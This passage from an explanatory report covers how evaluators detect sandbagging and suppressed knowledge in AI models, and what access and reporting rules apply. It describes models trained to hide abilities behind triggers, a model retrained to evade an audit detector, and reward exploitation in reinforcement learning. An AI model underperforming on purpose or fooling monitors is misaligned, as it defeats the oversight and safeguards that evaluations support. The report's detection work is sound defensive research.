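The blue team also trained activation probes to recognise dishonesty. It gave each model true and false statements along with an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character, and trained a linear classifier on the activations to identify which instruction the model had received. It then applied the classifier to the test transcripts.

Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. This was the best evidence in the first phase, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. Baobab's double negatives also set off the probe. Maple looked suspicious because the team had measured its normal score on a handful of short chats, and the effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. On tic-tac-toe, Cedar's probe scores tended to be higher when it played well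 than when it blundered.

The probes failed on Oak because their scores were no higher when it was hiding ability than when it wasn't. The blue team noticed something was wrong with the probes when it told Oak to underperform and the probe scores didn't rise as performance fell, so the team ignored the scores. Evaluators can run this check on any model that follows the instruction.

### One correct demonstration

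Once it could train the models, the blue team relied mainly on a very small amount of fine-tuning. For each test, it looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 consistently got right and the model being examined consistently got wrong. It trained the model repeatedly on Claude's solution to that one question, then gave it the whole test. The team expected a single example to teach an honest model little.

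The table gives the gains in percentage points, including results Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game. The figures in brackets show how much of the hidden performance came back when the red team supplied the trigger that unlocked the model. A dash means the blue team didn't have to judge that model on that test.

| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
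| BIG-Bench Hard | 17 (15) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| BigCodeBench | 9 (4) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intercode CTF | 28 (27) | 36 (13) | – | – | 7 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 17 (8) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41 (37) | – | 70 | 54 | – | 3 |

On every test where a model was hiding ability, training on one demonstration restored as much performance as the trigger did. The blue team caught Cedar this way. It ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises, so it never saw Oak rise from 28% to 64%, and it didn't train Yew at all. Baobab's 10-point gain in science was real, and the blue team continued to believe that Baobab was sandbagging.

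All these gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on the test.

Tic-tac-toe is a poor guide, again because a model can copy the winning moves. On the other four tests, a cut-off of 15 points would have separated both sandbagging models from all three harmless ones. But this cut-off was chosen after seeing which models were sandbagging, and the gap between the largest harmless gain (10 points) and the smallest sandbagging gain (17 points) is narrow. With more models, the two groups might well overlap.

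### Training on other tasks

An evaluator who has no correct solution to a dangerous task can try training the model on something harmless instead. This worked with Cedar, where training on one science question raised the hacking score by 17 points and brought the tic-tac-toe score to 100%. Training Oak on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking, because only one of its abilities was hidden. The method also produced false alarms, since the reference model gained about as much on the reasoning test from one programming example as from a reasoning example.

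The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models didn't improve, and most test scores went down.

Soopal and colleagues found that training on the right subject can still fail if the training prompts differ from the test prompts. Their model failed maths problems only when the prompt mentioned an audit. They fine-tuned it on 50 correct solutions with prompts that didn't mention one, and its score on prompts that did went from 4% to 1%. Evaluators' training examples should therefore match the test as closely as possible, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question).

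### Why restoring an ability is easier than proving concealment

Suppose a model is hiding $h$ points of performance, and the same training would add $g$ points to an honest model. The evaluator sees only the total gain:

$$\Delta = h + g$$

The evaluator needs only the score after training to decide on safeguards. If 64% on a hacking test is high enough to require protection, it doesn't matter how much of the increase had been hidden. But to report concealment, the evaluator has to show that $h$ is greater than zero, which requires knowing $g$. Baobab gained 10 points even though it had hidden none. Cedar gained 17 points in science, but its trigger restored only 8, so about 9 points may have been ordinary improvement.

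The natural way to estimate $g$ is to give an honest model the same training, as in a relearning test, but honest models gain different amounts from it. The reference model gained 10 points in reasoning, while Maple gained none because it had started at 91% and had less room to improve.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into training models on correct examples from dangerous-capability tests before relying on the scores. This would remove both deliberate and unintentional underperformance. The AI Security Institute's summary of the trial, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection is still worth pursuing because a model that sandbags might be deceptive in other ways. If a provider had arranged the low score, evaluators would also have reason to doubt the provider's other claims.

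Later work suggests that the demonstrations don't have to come from experts. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) fine-tuned sandbagging models on solutions from weaker models, then used reinforcement learning. The combination reliably restored performance in mathematics, science and programming, while reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit flaws in the scoring. The combination stopped working if the model could tell training from deployment, because the model then performed well in training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out that the tasks were short and that the experiment didn't separate honest failure from deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't make sandbagging easier to detect.

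### Methods tried after the game

Once everyone knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues tried several more methods. Adding noise to the weights improved the best score by an average factor of 1.09 on tests where a model was hiding ability and 1.04 where it wasn't. This effect was much weaker than in models told to sandbag. The improvement depended mostly on how far a model scored below its original version, and the pattern was about the same with the trigger present. Noise therefore seems to reveal underperformance whatever its cause.

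They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns that people can try to interpret. Patterns associated with errors and hedging were prominent in Cedar and Oak. But the strongest pattern during the tests in the unaltered model that both came from was associated with refusing unethical requests, although that model hadn't refused anything. A blue team could easily have read that as a sign of sandbagging.

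### How far the result can be trusted

The game was too limited to establish a detection rate. Even if the five models were a random sample of those an evaluator might meet, two correct verdicts out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Only one blue team took part, and it was short of time. Both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B, and every test had clear right answers, whereas much real research does not.

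Cedar and Oak may have been harder to catch than a model that decides for itself to sandbag. They had learned to underperform out of habit, so they didn't need to reason about it, and their written reasoning didn't reveal it. Their full performance may also have been easier to restore. Taylor and Bloom describe another model, Willow, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*. Willow is more likely to see itself as underperforming on purpose, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

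Nobody appears to have repeated the blind trial since. The closest later work, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of concealment. It released 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. Its most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts. A similar approach failed in the sandbagging game. One likely reason for the difference is that the right question can reveal a hidden loyalty, whereas a model that hides ability just gives another wrong answer.

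Soopal and colleagues retrained a sandbagging model to evade a known detector, which compared the style of the model's answers with and without a mention of an audit. After two rounds of retraining, the detector's score fell from 0.978 to 0.560, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mentioning the audit still cut the model's accuracy by 40 points. A provider that knows an evaluator's methods could make those methods look reliable while evading them.

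### What carries over to unlearning

The blue team never had to tell a model that was hiding an ability from one that had lost it, which is the case an evaluator of an unlearned model most needs to understand. The organisers had no reliable way to verify that a model had truly lost an ability, so they didn't allow harmless models to score more than 5 points below their originals on any test that counted. Baobab and Maple had both lost about 11 points on the hacking test as a side effect of the red team's changes, so the organisers dropped that test for those two models.

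Cedar and Oak had kept their abilities, but an unlearned model may have lost some of its knowledge. One demonstration can't supply hundreds of missing facts. It might still undo a general tendency to fail on a subject, much as five unrelated examples restored most of the biology score after RMU.

Oak is a partial exception. Its trigger raised its hacking score only from 28% to 41%, below the original model's 56%. After training on one demonstration, Oak scored 64% and the original model scored 63%. So Oak had also lost the use of some ability that its trigger didn't restore but a little training did. Unlearning that only suppresses a skill might be just as easy to reverse, though nobody tested that in the game.

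Training on other tasks may work better after unlearning than it did on Oak, since training on school maths problems restored most of an RMU model's biology score. Transcripts and deception probes are likely to do worse, since evaluators use them to look for pretence, which an unlearned model may not show. All the same false alarms would remain, because the harmless models also had odd habits, scored low for their size and improved with fine-tuning, as an unlearned model can.

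Taylor and colleagues also mention that developers could create sandbagging by mistake, for example if they tried to remove a dangerous capability but the unlearning was too shallow. The developer would believe the capability was gone, but an evaluator would be able to restore it with a few training examples. The model would then need the safeguards that go with its restored score, even though the developer had not tried to deceive anyone.

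## What access to require and how to report the result

Evaluators can rarely run every check, so when they report a low score, they should state what access the provider allowed and claim only what that access can support.

### What each level of access can show

Black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues use the term, can cover very different levels of access. One evaluator might have only the public product, while another might be able to query earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training), a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the submitted model with its safety filters off. Testing earlier checkpoints can show whether the score fell during training, and the provider can allow this without handing over any weights.

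| Access | Checks to run | What the results can support | What they can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Fresh questions, comparison across subjects, reworded questions | Suppression, if rewording recovers the knowledge; deletion of test items, if the model does much better on fresh questions | Absence of the knowledge |
| Earlier checkpoints, filters off | The same questions put to each version | Later training or a filter lowered the score | Whether lost knowledge is still in the weights |
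| Fine-tuning | A relearning test with a control; for skills, training on a correct demonstration | Suppression, or absence with some confidence | The provider's reasons |
| Weights and activations | Trace classifiers, edits to activations, noise, any kind of training | Suppression that other checks missed; signs of unlearning | Proof that nothing remains |
| Training records | Comparison of the forget set with the test | Whether the provider targeted a subject or a list of questions | Whether the unlearning worked |

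Deeper access also creates new ways to get a false positive. With the weights, an evaluator can search automatically for a string of tokens that makes the model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues point out that the string might carry the answers itself. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

and it takes only about 1,430 bits to specify the right answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions. They tested this by optimising a string on a small Llama model that they had overtrained on the test. When they put the string in front of the questions for the ordinary version, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had unlearned nothing. An evaluator who uses an optimised string should therefore try it on a control model too.

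Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might suit minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk. This is risky if a model is judged to pose little risk because of its low score, since a model that had unlearned the subject would then get the least scrutiny. It would be safer to base the level of access on the training compute and on what the provider's previous model could do, since unlearning doesn't lower either of them.

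### What to ask the provider for

The easiest thing to request is the provider's signed answers to two questions. Did anyone train this model, or a model it derives from, to lose knowledge or do worse on any subject? Will customers get the version submitted for testing? OpenAI has given a similar assurance, according to Charnock and colleagues, by attesting to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. Signed answers don't prove anything about the model, but a provider that signs them would have to make a false statement to hide the truth, not just keep quiet.

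The evaluator should also ask to query the last checkpoint from before any unlearning. If it scores as low as the submitted model, unlearning didn't cause the low score and the model may never have had the capability. If it scores much higher, later training removed or suppressed some of the capability. The checkpoint's score also serves as the baseline for working out what share of the knowledge returns in a relearning test. For estimating the model's size or finding out whether it trained on a book, the checkpoint is better than the submitted model because it predates any unlearning of the relevant facts or text.

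A provider could give evaluators a checkpoint that has already been through unlearning. This is harder to hide if evaluators ask for several checkpoints, because knowledge of a subject normally grows during training and a sudden drop would stand out.

Turning off filters and refusals shows whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking its answers. This can make a very large difference, as it did with Claude Fable 5. The version without refusal training may also help show when the unlearning happened. If that version has the knowledge and the submitted model doesn't, the loss probably happened after the two versions diverged. If neither has it, the provider may have removed it earlier or never trained the model on the subject.

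A record of the unlearning should include the forget set, the method, the date, the reason and the scores before and after. The record is the best way to tell whether a provider removed a whole subject or only the tested items. It also helps evaluators run a more sensitive relearning test. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP biology with multiple-choice questions in one model and scientific texts in another. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who doesn't know the format might stop too early and conclude that the knowledge is gone.

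Evaluators need permission to fine-tune the submitted model on their own data so they can test whether the knowledge is suppressed or removed. A public fine-tuning service may filter out questions about dangerous biology, so the provider would need to turn off that filter.

The provider can help identify the tested version by supplying a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. The hash doesn't show that the provider's public servers run the same weights. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can certify what it is running, could in principle show this. Charnock and colleagues discuss enclaves as a safe way to give evaluators deeper access, but expect that they must become more efficient before they work reliably at scale. For now, the evaluator should also repeat the test through an ordinary account after launch.

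If a provider will grant only one of these requests, permission to fine-tune is usually the most useful, because it gives direct evidence of what someone could make the model do. If the dispute is about copying or size, the evaluator should ask for the training-data records or the parameter count instead.

### Why providers refuse

Providers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. It could lead to leaks, and a fine-tuned copy that has recovered dangerous knowledge is itself dangerous. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry technical know-how from one to another.

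Most of these risks are manageable. The provider can keep the weights on its own servers, let the evaluator work on site, and delete the fine-tuned copy after the test. Charnock and colleagues recommend using temporary accounts that shut off automatically, requiring confidentiality agreements, and limiting each person's access to what they need. The provider might not have to hand over the whole forget set either. It could let the evaluator search the set for test questions or view it in a supervised reading room.

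Logs are harder to agree on. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record which files an evaluator opens and what operations they perform. But if the logs include the evaluator's questions, the provider gets a copy of a private test and could use it as its next forget set. One compromise is to log connections and file transfers but not the content of prompts.

Evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluator and adopting a standard protocol so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate every detail. But a few days aren't enough. In the blind trial, the team looking for sandbagging ran out of time after the equivalent of seven and a half working days for four people. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the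 model changes during that time, the evaluator should repeat the main tests on the final version.

A refusal isn't evidence of concealment, because a provider with nothing to hide has the same reasons to refuse. The report should list each refusal and the conclusion it prevented.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 (European Commission text, consolidated to July 2026) puts a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged partly by benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Unlearning might lower a model's benchmark scores, but it can't reduce the computation already used to train it.

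When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex lists the number of parameters first. A model that had forgotten rare facts might mislead an outsider about its size, but the Commission can ask the provider, because Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that gave a false parameter count would risk a fine, but making a model forget the founding years of museums while reporting its true size would not break this rule.

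The European Commission's enforcement powers over the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, evaluate a model if documents are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the weights, the servers that host the model and anything the provider's own employees can use. The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can order it to turn off logging of the Commission's access. These powers extend to experts the Commission appoints, but not to an evaluator working under a private agreement.

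The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which providers can sign as a way to comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties.

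Four of the code's provisions bear directly on unlearning:

- Evaluations must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, "e.g. sandbagging". Elicitation must at least match what relevant misuse actors could do. For a model with public weights, that should include fine-tuning, although the code doesn't say so explicitly.
- Evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, activations and the version with the fewest safety mitigations.
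- Before launch, the provider must give the AI Office a report that describes the training method, all safety mitigations, and the differences between versions.
- If the provider deliberately changes a model and releases the new version, it must first reassess the risks and update the report.

Submitting an unlearned model for testing and then selling the original would be very hard to reconcile with these rules. The rules are less clear about undisclosed unlearning in the model that customers get. The code defines deception as behaviour by the model, which doesn't obviously cover a developer that makes the model forget. Its examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data and training a model to refuse, but not unlearning.

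The provider would still have trouble justifying its failure to disclose the unlearning. If it says it used unlearning for safety, the code requires disclosure, and an evaluator has a strong case for access to the version without unlearning. If it says the purpose was something else, it loses the best innocent explanation for targeting a test of dangerous knowledge. It would still have to describe its training method as well, but only at a high level, and it might argue that one round of unlearning is too small a detail to include.

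A low score can reduce a provider's duties under the code. If a model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on light benchmarks and meets two other conditions, the provider doesn't need an outside evaluation. One condition is that the models have no known differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A provider that knew its unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge would struggle to meet that condition.

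Misleading a private evaluator doesn't appear to be a separate offence in the articles on information and access. The false result could still reach the AI Office, because the provider has to include available outside evaluations in its report. It is unsettled whether that would justify a fine without a formal request for information, and no known case has tested it.

### California and New York

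California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban may well cover a signed answer to an evaluator, because it isn't limited to published documents.

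A developer would probably be making a misleading statement if it announced that its model lacks the knowledge to help with biological weapons when its own tests show that a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. If it had tested for recovery, found none and turned out to be wrong, it could rely on the good-faith exemption. The outcome is harder to predict if it published an accurate low score without mentioning the unlearning, because the law forbids misleading statements but doesn't explicitly require developers to disclose unlearning. Unlearning meant to hide copied books or a model's size would usually fall outside the ban, since neither concerns catastrophic risk.

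The penalties are small. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

It is less clear whether undisclosed unlearning would breach New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared the two states' bills before enactment, suggests that both prohibited false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, but New York's act changed after that comparison. The answer depends on whether the final wording covers omissions and whether it requires the developer to have known that it was misleading people.

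### What companies and evaluators report now

Companies already describe some of their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their reports with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in some tests on biological and similar weapons, results that count as a success if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Repeated attempts can reveal knowledge that a model seldom expresses, but they suit written answers better than multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses independently among four options each time will be right at least once in five attempts about 76% of the time.

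In June 2026, Anthropic checked Claude Mythos 5 for refusals and deliberate failure. Those checks wouldn't reveal knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

To account for unlearning, an evaluator could publish a model's score as submitted next to its score after fine-tuning. Vals AI made a similar comparison in September 2026, when it published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without fallback models. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that it had tried to selectively reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, and scores from before and after the attempt would have made that disclosure much more informative.

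### Four verdicts

A verdict should apply to one version of a model and one subject.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Held-out facts don't return after fine-tuning, and the same procedure works on a model with known hidden knowledge | How much knowledge the test could have missed |
| Suppressed | Knowledge returns that wasn't in the prompts or training data, and a control gains much less | How much returned, and how much effort it took |
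| Missing from the test only | The model does much better on fresh questions, while other models find both sets equally hard | The fresh score, which should replace the original one |
| Undetermined | Anything less | The access that would settle the question |

"Absent" can mean that the provider removed the knowledge or that the model never had it. Evaluators can usually tell which from an earlier checkpoint, but the difference doesn't matter for safeguards. Two verdicts can also apply to the same model, because unlearning may remove some facts and suppress others.

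Each verdict needs a level of confidence. Confidence should be low if the verdict rests on the public product alone, and moderate if it rests on a relearning test with one good control. It should be high only if several controls agree and the training records support the result. When the capability being tested is a skill, models with no concealed capability also improve after a demonstration, so "undetermined" will often be the right verdict on concealment, even when the restored score is high enough to require safeguards.

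In a separate part of the report, the evaluator can state whether and when the provider disclosed the unlearning. An accusation of deception would need evidence of intent, such as a record that the provider chose the forget set to lower the score. If the test was meant to estimate the model's size or detect copied text, the evaluator should report only that the model is at least a certain size, or that the test found no copying.

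### An invented case

In this invented example, a new model scores 31% on a test of 400 four-option biology questions. The provider's previous model scored 71%, and a score of 50% would lead to stronger safeguards.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Count the refusals | 20 of 400 | Even 20 more correct answers would give only 36% |
| Turn off the filters | 32% | The filters aren't the cause |
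| Ask 400 fresh questions | 33% | The provider didn't remove only the published questions |
| Test nine related subjects | Higher than the previous model in eight | The new model isn't weaker in general |
| Reword the questions | 35% with the best prompt, on questions not used to choose it | No clear recovery |

The verdict at this stage is "undetermined". The profile suggests that something happened to the model's knowledge of biology, but these checks can't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

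The evaluator asks for more access. The provider replies that it unlearned a set of biology papers for safety. It won't share the weights, but it allows fine-tuning through an interface and provides the checkpoint from before the unlearning, which scores 72%. The evaluator then fine-tunes three models on 200 of the fresh questions and tests them on the other 200. The submitted model scores 61%, the earlier checkpoint 73%, and a control that never had the knowledge 35%. The share of the knowledge that returned is

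$$R = \frac{61-35}{73-35} = \frac{26}{38} \approx 68\%.$$

If the errors in the three scores are independent, the 95% range is about 47% to 90%. After launch, the evaluator repeats the original test through an ordinary account. The served model scores 30%, which gives no sign that the provider switched versions. The final wording could be:

> We conclude with moderate confidence that the model's biology knowledge was suppressed. The submitted model scored 32% in biology with its filters off. After we fine-tuned it on 200 questions, it scored 61% on 200 others, while a control scored 35%. We estimate that 68% of the lost knowledge returned (95% range 47% to 90%). The provider disclosed the unlearning when we asked and gave safety as its reason. We did not have access to the weights or the forget set, and we have no evidence that the provider meant to mislead us.

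If the provider publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune on biology, it should choose safeguards based on the 61%. If it does neither, the 32% is a better guide to what users can get from the model, as long as no jailbreak recovers the knowledge and nobody steals the weights.

If the submitted model had scored only 36% after fine-tuning, one point above the control, the verdict could have been "absent", provided the same procedure had worked on a model with known hidden knowledge. With 200 questions, though, the 95% range for that one-point gap extends to about 10 points, so evaluators would have to report that up to about 27% of the lost knowledge might still be recoverable. With 1,000 questions and the same scores, that limit would fall to about 14%.
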